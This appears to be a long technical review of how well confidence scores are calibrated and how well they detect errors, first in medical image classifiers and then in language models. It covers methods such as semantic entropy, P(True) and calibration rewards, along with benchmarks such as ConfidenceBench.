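Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 chest X-rays a score of 0.8, and 800 of those outputs are right. It is right on 120 of the 200 images from a portable scanner (60%) and on 680 of the other 800 (85%). The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, although the score is 0.20 too high for the first group and 0.05 too low for the second.

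Giving the first group 0.6 and the second 0.85 would correct both errors. It would also raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.625, because portable images, which are riskier, would now get lower scores. Calibrating within groups can therefore improve error detection, even when calibrating the average doesn't.

Software that outlines liver tumours on CT scans showed a similar reversal. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, two of the three models were overconfident on one collection of scans and underconfident on another. A reliability diagram for each collection shows this reversal, but the ECE alone does not.

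A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated in many groups at once. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2025 result that connects it with error detection. Engineers can train a second model to predict, from the input, where the first one will be wrong. If the second model finds errors better than the first model's confidence score does, the score is miscalibrated for at least one group. If no such model does better, the score is in effect multicalibrated.

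### What happens when the data change

A change in how common a disease is can by itself ruin calibration. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emergency patients have a finding, and a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to 80 of them and to 20 of the 800 patients without it. The score is calibrated, because 80 of those 100 patients have the finding. In a screening programme where only 20 in 1,000 people have it, the same classifier would give 0.8 to about 8 people with the finding and 25 without, so only about 25% of the people with that score would have it. The images needn't look any different, and the order of the scores doesn't change. If only the prevalence has changed, knowing the new prevalence is enough to correct the scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) cites methods that estimate it from unlabelled cases.

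Changes in the images are harder to correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of methods for improving calibration. According to Minderer and colleagues, it found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data became less like the training data, and that the methods that worked best on familiar data did not necessarily work best on the changed data.

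Two years later, Minderer and colleagues saw the same decline in newer classifiers, but it was much slower in some families. They used ImageNet photographs with blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity. Vision Transformers lost calibration more slowly than older networks. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but mostly better calibrated on badly damaged ones. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs were also best calibrated on several other collections, including drawings and sculptures. This is consistent with the 2019 result, which was about choosing a correction method rather than a network. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describes calibration on familiar data as a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

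In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), temperatures fitted on ImageNet made every model worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a standard network misclassified them. The ordering of cases can also get worse. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer classifier on tissue images from a different hospital system, and other classifiers on increasingly damaged photographs. The results fell further below perfect ordering as the images changed more. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the coverage of intervals fell under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift.

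But confidence scores don't always become less informative at a new hospital. Konuk and colleagues tested an ordinary network on data from two hospitals it had not been trained on. It made more errors there than on data from familiar hospitals, with an F1 of 0.72 compared with 0.79, but its scores were about as informative. Its ECE was 0.039, compared with 0.047, and its error-detection AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.73.

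### Are newer scores better than softmax confidence?

On familiar data, more elaborate scores have not reliably beaten ordinary softmax confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* found none that did so consistently across its datasets. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical images under realistic shifts in which no single score performed best in every setting.

Kalita and Singh tested an intuitive alternative in 201 evaluations. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a slight rotation or a change in brightness, and measured how stable the label and its confidence were. On clean images, this consistency score detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They explain this result with a short proof that a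 small alteration can change the label only if the winning logit's lead is small compared with the change in the logits. The softmax score already reflects that lead, so the extra test adds little.

The consistency score was much better than softmax confidence at separating clean images from those altered to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered images tended to get higher confidence scores than the clean ones.

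The best method also depends on the task in the benchmark of uncertainty methods included with the software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026). For deciding which ImageNet photographs to refer, a single network was highly competitive, although some ensemble-based methods did better. For recognising images of a kind absent from the training data, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network.

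### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar image

*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* notes that a chest X-ray classifier may receive an X-ray of a hand by mistake. Ordinary training teaches the network where the boundary between its labels lies but doesn't penalise it for being confident about images unlike those it was trained on, so it may still give the hand a high confidence score.

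A network might reduce each image to a single number *x*, with normal images near −1 and pneumonia images near 1, and compute the logit for pneumonia as 3*x*. A typical pneumonia image then gets a score of 0.95. A strange image with *x* = 5 gets 0.9999997, even though the training data contained nothing like it, because the score measures distance from the decision boundary rather than similarity to the training images.

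Many real networks behave in a similar way far from their training data. Their units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, so once an input moves far enough in one direction, the logits change linearly. The gaps between the logits then usually keep growing, and the largest softmax score approaches 1. Pixel values are limited, so odd images tend to get high confidence but aren't guaranteed to. An unfamiliar image can also land near the boundary and get a low score. Even low scores can mislead when software scores each finding separately, because an image of a hand that scores low for every chest finding gets the same result as a normal chest.

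*The dashboard says "perfect"* describes an extreme case in software that detects attacks on computer networks. One version, tested on traffic from a later year, labelled everything harmless with a confidence above 0.99. A monitoring method that estimates accuracy by counting the scores above a threshold therefore estimated that this version was 100% accurate. In the liver-tumour study, a transformer had an average confidence of about 0.98 on scans where it had failed completely. The other two models averaged between 0.41 and 0.46 on scans where they had failed completely, low enough for a threshold to catch many of the failures.

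### What local data, ensembles and distance scores can recover

Engineers can use labelled cases from the place of use to fit a new temperature and correct scores that are too high or too low on average. For a yes-or-no finding, this won't improve how the scores rank cases, but a score of 0.8 can again mean roughly an 80% chance. The referral threshold also needs checking. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not suit a new setting, and they recommend collecting local data.

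A modest number of labelled cases is enough for a rough check. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 cases will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and one from 400 cases by about 2. But each group needs enough labelled cases of its own. If only 20 of 400 labelled X-rays come from the portable scanner, the estimate for that scanner will be very rough. Someone also has to establish the right answers, for example from later CT scans, and repeat the check when equipment or patients change.

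Ensembles can improve how confidence scores rank cases, without local labels. If one network gives two images 0.9 but the others agree with it only on the first, averaging lowers the score of the second. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks came closest to perfect ordering. At the hospitals new to Konuk and colleagues' system, the ensemble made fewer errors than a single network (F1 of 0.76 against 0.72), but its scores were no better at detecting errors (AUROC of 0.75 against 0.76). Ensembles still need extra computation and don't reveal mistakes that their networks share.

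Distance-based scores measure unfamiliarity more directly. Engineers run the training cases through the network and record the values in one of its inner layers. They average these values for each label to get a centroid, then measure how far a new case lies from each centroid. In the one-number example, the strange image at 5 is 4 away from the nearest centroid, while typical training images are close to theirs. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the training cases spread in each direction. A distance of 4 is suspicious in a direction where the training cases vary by 1, but not where they vary by 10.

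Lee and Tok (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, used each case's distances from the centroids in a system that assesses the movements of stroke patients. These distances identified uncertain cases better than the network's probabilities did, but the data came from only 15 stroke survivors and 10 healthy people, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. Their method also passes the distances through a softmax, which keeps the differences between them but loses how far the case is from all the centroids. A system meant to reject hand X-rays would therefore need the original distances.

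The energy score takes less computation because it needs only the logits. It is based on the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all the labels, where z is a label's logit. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.1 and logits of 14, 11 and 10 give 14.1, although softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities. Low values can indicate an unfamiliar input. The chest X-ray system mentioned above uses both energy and Mahalanobis distance to detect such inputs.

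Both kinds of score still need a threshold, which engineers have to choose using examples of what the system should accept. A strict threshold may reject good images from a new scanner. Distance scores also can't replace confidence scores, because an ambiguous chest X-ray can closely resemble the training images and still get the wrong label.

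## How do language models express confidence, and how well calibrated are they?

A chest X-ray classifier assigns a probability to each finding on a fixed list. A language model writing a free-form answer instead produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its softmax gives probabilities for the next token, not for the truth of the answer. There are four main ways to get a confidence score for the whole answer: read the token probabilities, ask the model for a percentage, ask it whether its own answer is true, or have it answer several times and see how far the answers agree.

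### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, so a longer answer looks less certain just because it is longer. The usual correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note that this correction has had some success in practice but little theory behind it.

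Token probabilities split the probability of one meaning among the different ways to phrase it, so they reflect an answer's wording as well as how likely it is to be true. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" might give a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital is Paris". The most likely answer gets only 0.5, although all three are right.

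Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem when each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt labelled each option with a letter, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of tests. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

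Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model already produces them, but some commercial services don't reveal them. They are also harder to interpret in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The answer has usually appeared in those steps already, so its tokens get high probabilities whether or not it is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens in one such model and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. The averages still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly often, with an error-detection AUROC of 0.72.

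### A stated percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100 with the answer, and defines 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among four options. This method works with any chatbot and takes only a few extra tokens.

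The confidence score a language model states is generated text like the rest of its answer, and it need not match the probabilities inside the network. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the score changes with the phrasing of the prompt. The score may be inaccurate because the model lacks information about its own reliability, or because it has that information but expresses it badly.

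Models also tend to give the same few high confidence scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on a large set of maths questions, drawing ten answers to each question. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at high values even for wrong answers.

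### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues developed a method that uses a second prompt to score a model's answer. After the model answers a question, the second prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposal, and offers two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. The score, which they call P(True), is the probability the model assigns to (A). Because the reply is a single letter, the probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer. The method needs one more short run of the model and access to its token probabilities.

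With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 0.5. With 20 solved examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples mainly improved calibration rather than how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code.

A related method predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share of 30 attempts at each question that were right. This score had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task, its AUROC was only 0.61 after training on trivia alone, but 0.85 when the training included that task. A trained score like this may need refitting for new material, as may a temperature fitted on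 one kind of image.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answers disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues developed a score for this disagreement, called semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers vary in meaning.

Their procedure starts by drawing ten answers to the question. Another language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together, while "Lyon" starts a new group. If *P(c)* is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

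SE = − sum over groups of P(c) × ln P(c)

Suppose the question is which protein a cancer drug targets, and seven answers name one protein, two name another and one names a third. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 with natural logarithms (1.16 bits). If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed in meaning, it would be 2.30. If all ten meant the same thing but used ten different wordings, the semantic entropy would be 0, but entropy computed over the wordings would be 2.30.

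The example uses the simpler of two versions, which counts the answers in each group and so doesn't need token probabilities. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The two performed similarly. Both produce an uncertainty score, so the 0.80 in the example is not a probability. The share of the largest group, here 0.7, could serve as a confidence score, though not necessarily a calibrated one.

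Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy over wordings. The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

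Measuring semantic entropy takes more computation, because the model has to generate ten answers instead of one and their meanings have to be compared. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so reported uncertainty about a launch date that the model had given consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, so the method doesn't flag the error.

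Long texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different facts. The researchers' software split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. The average semantic entropy over a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

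### How post-training changes calibration

Developers first create a base model by training a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They minimise the log loss, which favours accurate probabilities. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot, using examples of good replies and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This second stage rewards good replies whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate.

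Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. Post-training improved accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format that ordinary users get raised it further, to 0.22. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

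Part of this miscalibration is easy to correct if the token probabilities are available. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

A chat user who can't change the temperature can instead put the model's answer in their own message and ask how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method.

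Researchers haven't settled which method suits post-trained models best. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which stated percentages were better calibrated than token probabilities. In their own tests, P(True) had a lower expected calibration error than stated percentages for all six chatbots. However, they asked about each question's four options separately, and three were wrong, so their test gives more weight to overconfidence about wrong options than a test of only the model's chosen answer would.

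### Training with a reward for honest probabilities

In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts as well. Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the confidence the model states. The reward is

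R = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one with 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 0.1 earns −0.01. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals *p*, the probability that its answer is right. The average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

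Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that reports its confidence honestly would receive an average reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). That is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0, so training could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Replacing the Brier term with the log loss causes the same problem, because an honest 60% answer would receive 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

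Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward, while ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

The improvement was smaller on six sets of questions unlike those used in training. The base model had an average ECE of 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21, which is still a large average error of 21 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself, since instructing the ordinarily trained model to think about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

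Two studies from 2026 try to improve on this method. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a model's confidence before reasoning should match its success rate on the question, while its confidence afterwards should reflect whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its confidence should be 0.6 at the start of every attempt, then end near 1 for the successful attempts and near 0 for the others, as far as the model can tell them apart. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to state both numbers, each with its own target, cut the ECE on maths problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single number.

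Wang and colleagues found that calibration rewards don't undo the clustering of confidence scores at high values. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model produces, so a model that rarely states 0.3 gets little feedback on when 0.3 would have been right. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues, its accuracy fell by 39% from an easier set of maths problems to a harder one, but its average confidence fell by only 10%.

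Their remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt each problem 50 times and give each attempt a confidence halfway between the success rate across all 50 and that attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 attempts succeed, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This extra step cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and raised the AUROC slightly on both. It also lowered the average ECE for four other calibration rewards. Calibration still carried over imperfectly to unfamiliar subjects, where the ECE remained about twice as high as on maths.

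### ConfidenceBench

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their leading models, so outsiders have to rely on independent tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

ConfidenceBench, released by ffrench-Constant and colleagues in July 2026, tested 15 commercial models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Fifty questions covered each of four subjects: spatial reasoning, calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times, giving its confidence as a percentage each time.

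The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would get 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and a single human tester got 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser.

The guesser is wrong three times out of four and gets a good score only because its failure is so predictable, so it is a less natural baseline than it seems. A more informative comparison assigns all of a model's answers the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy *a*, which gives a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). If the model's own percentages score no better than that, varying them has added nothing. The last column of the table shows *a*(1 − *a*) for each model, calculated from the published accuracies.

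| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
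| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, the percentages from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were somewhat useful, even though both models scored worse than the random guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages were about as useful as a constant percentage, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant. The human tester was less accurate than the two best models but gained the most from varying the percentages.

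Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse at the high one, at 0.121. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind both older Gemini models.

With only 200 questions, small differences in score mean little. The scores of the two best models varied by about 0.01 from run to run, so their lead of 0.002 over the human tester is not evidence that they are better calibrated than people. There was only one tester, who had internet access and one minute per question. The questions are all in English, and they are private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking them. A quarter of the questions are unanswerable by design, so a model can improve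 its score considerably by recognising that type and giving a confidence of 25%. Obviously unanswerable questions would be less common in a hospital or law firm.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and published their analysis plan in advance. The models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident mainly on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions and reading exercises. People show the same pattern, probably because confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

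The researchers built a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true chance was 10%. Overall, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and the six ordinary chat models had one of 0.150. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, so the difference lay in the stated chances. Reasoning models can still be overconfident, as the maths results of Wang and colleagues show, but on LifeEval their stated confidence followed the difficulty much more closely than the chat models' did.

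A newer model was far too optimistic on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then worked on them for up to three weeks. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine.

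The expected calibration error was 0.51 and the Brier score was 0.351. A forecast of 10% for every problem would have had a Brier score of 0.093, though nobody could have known beforehand to choose 10%. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could have used the forecasts to decide which problems to start with, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

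These figures don't apply to everyday questions. The model made its forecasts before attempting the problems, so it had no solution to examine. Keeping only problems with a forecast above 50% also selects those whose difficulty the model underestimated, which makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on a random set of problems. With only nine successes, the AUROC could easily have been quite different.

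### Guessing and declining to answer

A model can guess at every question, never indicating that it lacks an answer, and still be calibrated if it gives its guesses low percentages. Another model may decline to answer whenever it is uncertain, without stating any percentage.

As with flagging an X-ray, the best threshold for answering depends on how serious an error is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *w* points and declining earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *w* / (1 + *w*). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty it is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, who point out that most benchmarks have no penalty and so encourage confident guessing.

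The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it doesn't get right. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20 times.

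When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The best models have since done better. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in one of the firm's 2026 rankings, 67%, so it answered at most a third of the questions wrongly. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so later results aren't directly comparable.

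A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. If it declines to answer nearly every question, it makes few errors but is of little use. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed beside that ranking, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A high rate doesn't prove poor calibration either, because a model that often guesses might still give accurate confidence percentages if the prompt asked for them. But a user who sees only a fluent answer, without a percentage, can't tell whether the model guessed.

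## Which errors do language models' uncertainty scores miss?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's repeated answers differ in meaning, so it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Any other score based on agreement between samples has the same limit.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its samples all agree for 640 of the right answers and 50 of the 200 wrong ones. A user who accepts only these 690 answers cuts the error rate from 20% to 7%. Of the 310 answers that vary between samples, 150 (48%) are wrong. Agreement is therefore useful, but no threshold on semantic entropy can separate the 50 remaining errors from the 640 right answers.

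Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They compared a model's main answer to each trivia or science question with 15 more samples, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They measured each score's error-detection AUROC once with only self-consistent errors and once with only inconsistent ones. The ranges below cover four open models and two sets of questions.

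| Score | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three scores on inconsistent errors but mostly worse than chance on self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because an error repeated in every sample can tie with a right answer or look more certain than it, but can't look less certain. In the invented example, 80% of the right answers would tie with such an error and the other 20% would look less certain, which gives an AUROC of 0.4. P(True) and token probabilities also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because neither score compares samples.

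A single overall AUROC hides this difference because it averages the two results, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 on the 150 inconsistent errors in the example and 0.40 on the 50 consistent ones, its overall AUROC would be about 0.78.

### Do stronger models make fewer consistent errors?

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a larger model made 50 inconsistent errors in the example instead of 150, its total errors would halve, but semantic entropy could catch at most half of the remaining errors instead of three quarters.

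*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Participants in a university course drew 50 answers to each assigned question. GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent, but the two were about equally accurate overall.

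Not all of this agreement reflects firm beliefs about science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the order of the options influenced its answers. The answer key also seems to be wrong for a few of the questions. In a small check with ten samples per question, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

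Agreement was still positively correlated with being right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. In a simulation, Ding stopped drawing samples once they agreed, which reduced the number of samples by 60% on average without changing the error rate.

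Newer models can be confidently wrong too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models three texts to match to authors of different ages. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. Three other models averaged 0.69 to 1.05 correct matches per session, where random matching would average 1, yet their mean stated confidence was 73% to 88%. For two of the three, the errors followed a pattern. One task can't show how often such errors occur elsewhere.

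### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that this can't explain. They selected trivia and search-engine questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then added a short introduction before each question. In one version, the user sounds like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students are taking a test. The researchers kept the cases in which the model now gave a wrong answer.

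Researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Chat versions of the models were more overconfident than base versions. About 20% of errors had a probability above 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and above 0.9 in the chat version.

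Llama's chat version, for example, correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the child's introduction, it incorrectly answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98.

Any imperfect score will put some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind. Comparing the two introductions gives better evidence. Mistral's chat version was confidently wrong after both introductions on 36% of the trivia questions that it got confidently wrong after at least one. Random selections of its errors overlapped by only 8%.

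The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers graded answers by matching text. Two of the six examples they print as errors are arguably right. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", but the answer key has "biodiversity". Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, it named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake, while the key has June Lockhart from the original series. The researchers did remove between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors as doubtful.

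These errors were also uncommon. Models got about 2% to 20% of the retained questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction, and only some of those errors were confident.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* also found that in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from chat versions of Qwen and Llama models, the model had assigned substantial probability to the right answer when it began its reply. This share rose with model size.

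### Hedged answers and confident errors

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that researchers should separate confident errors from answers that express doubt, since a user who reads "I'm not sure" already has a reason to check. To sort a model's wrong answers, they asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. They distinguish three kinds of wrong response:

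- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these variations corrects.
- A confabulation is an error that no variation corrects, and the model never expresses doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty covers questions that the model never answers correctly but on which it hedges or declines at least once.

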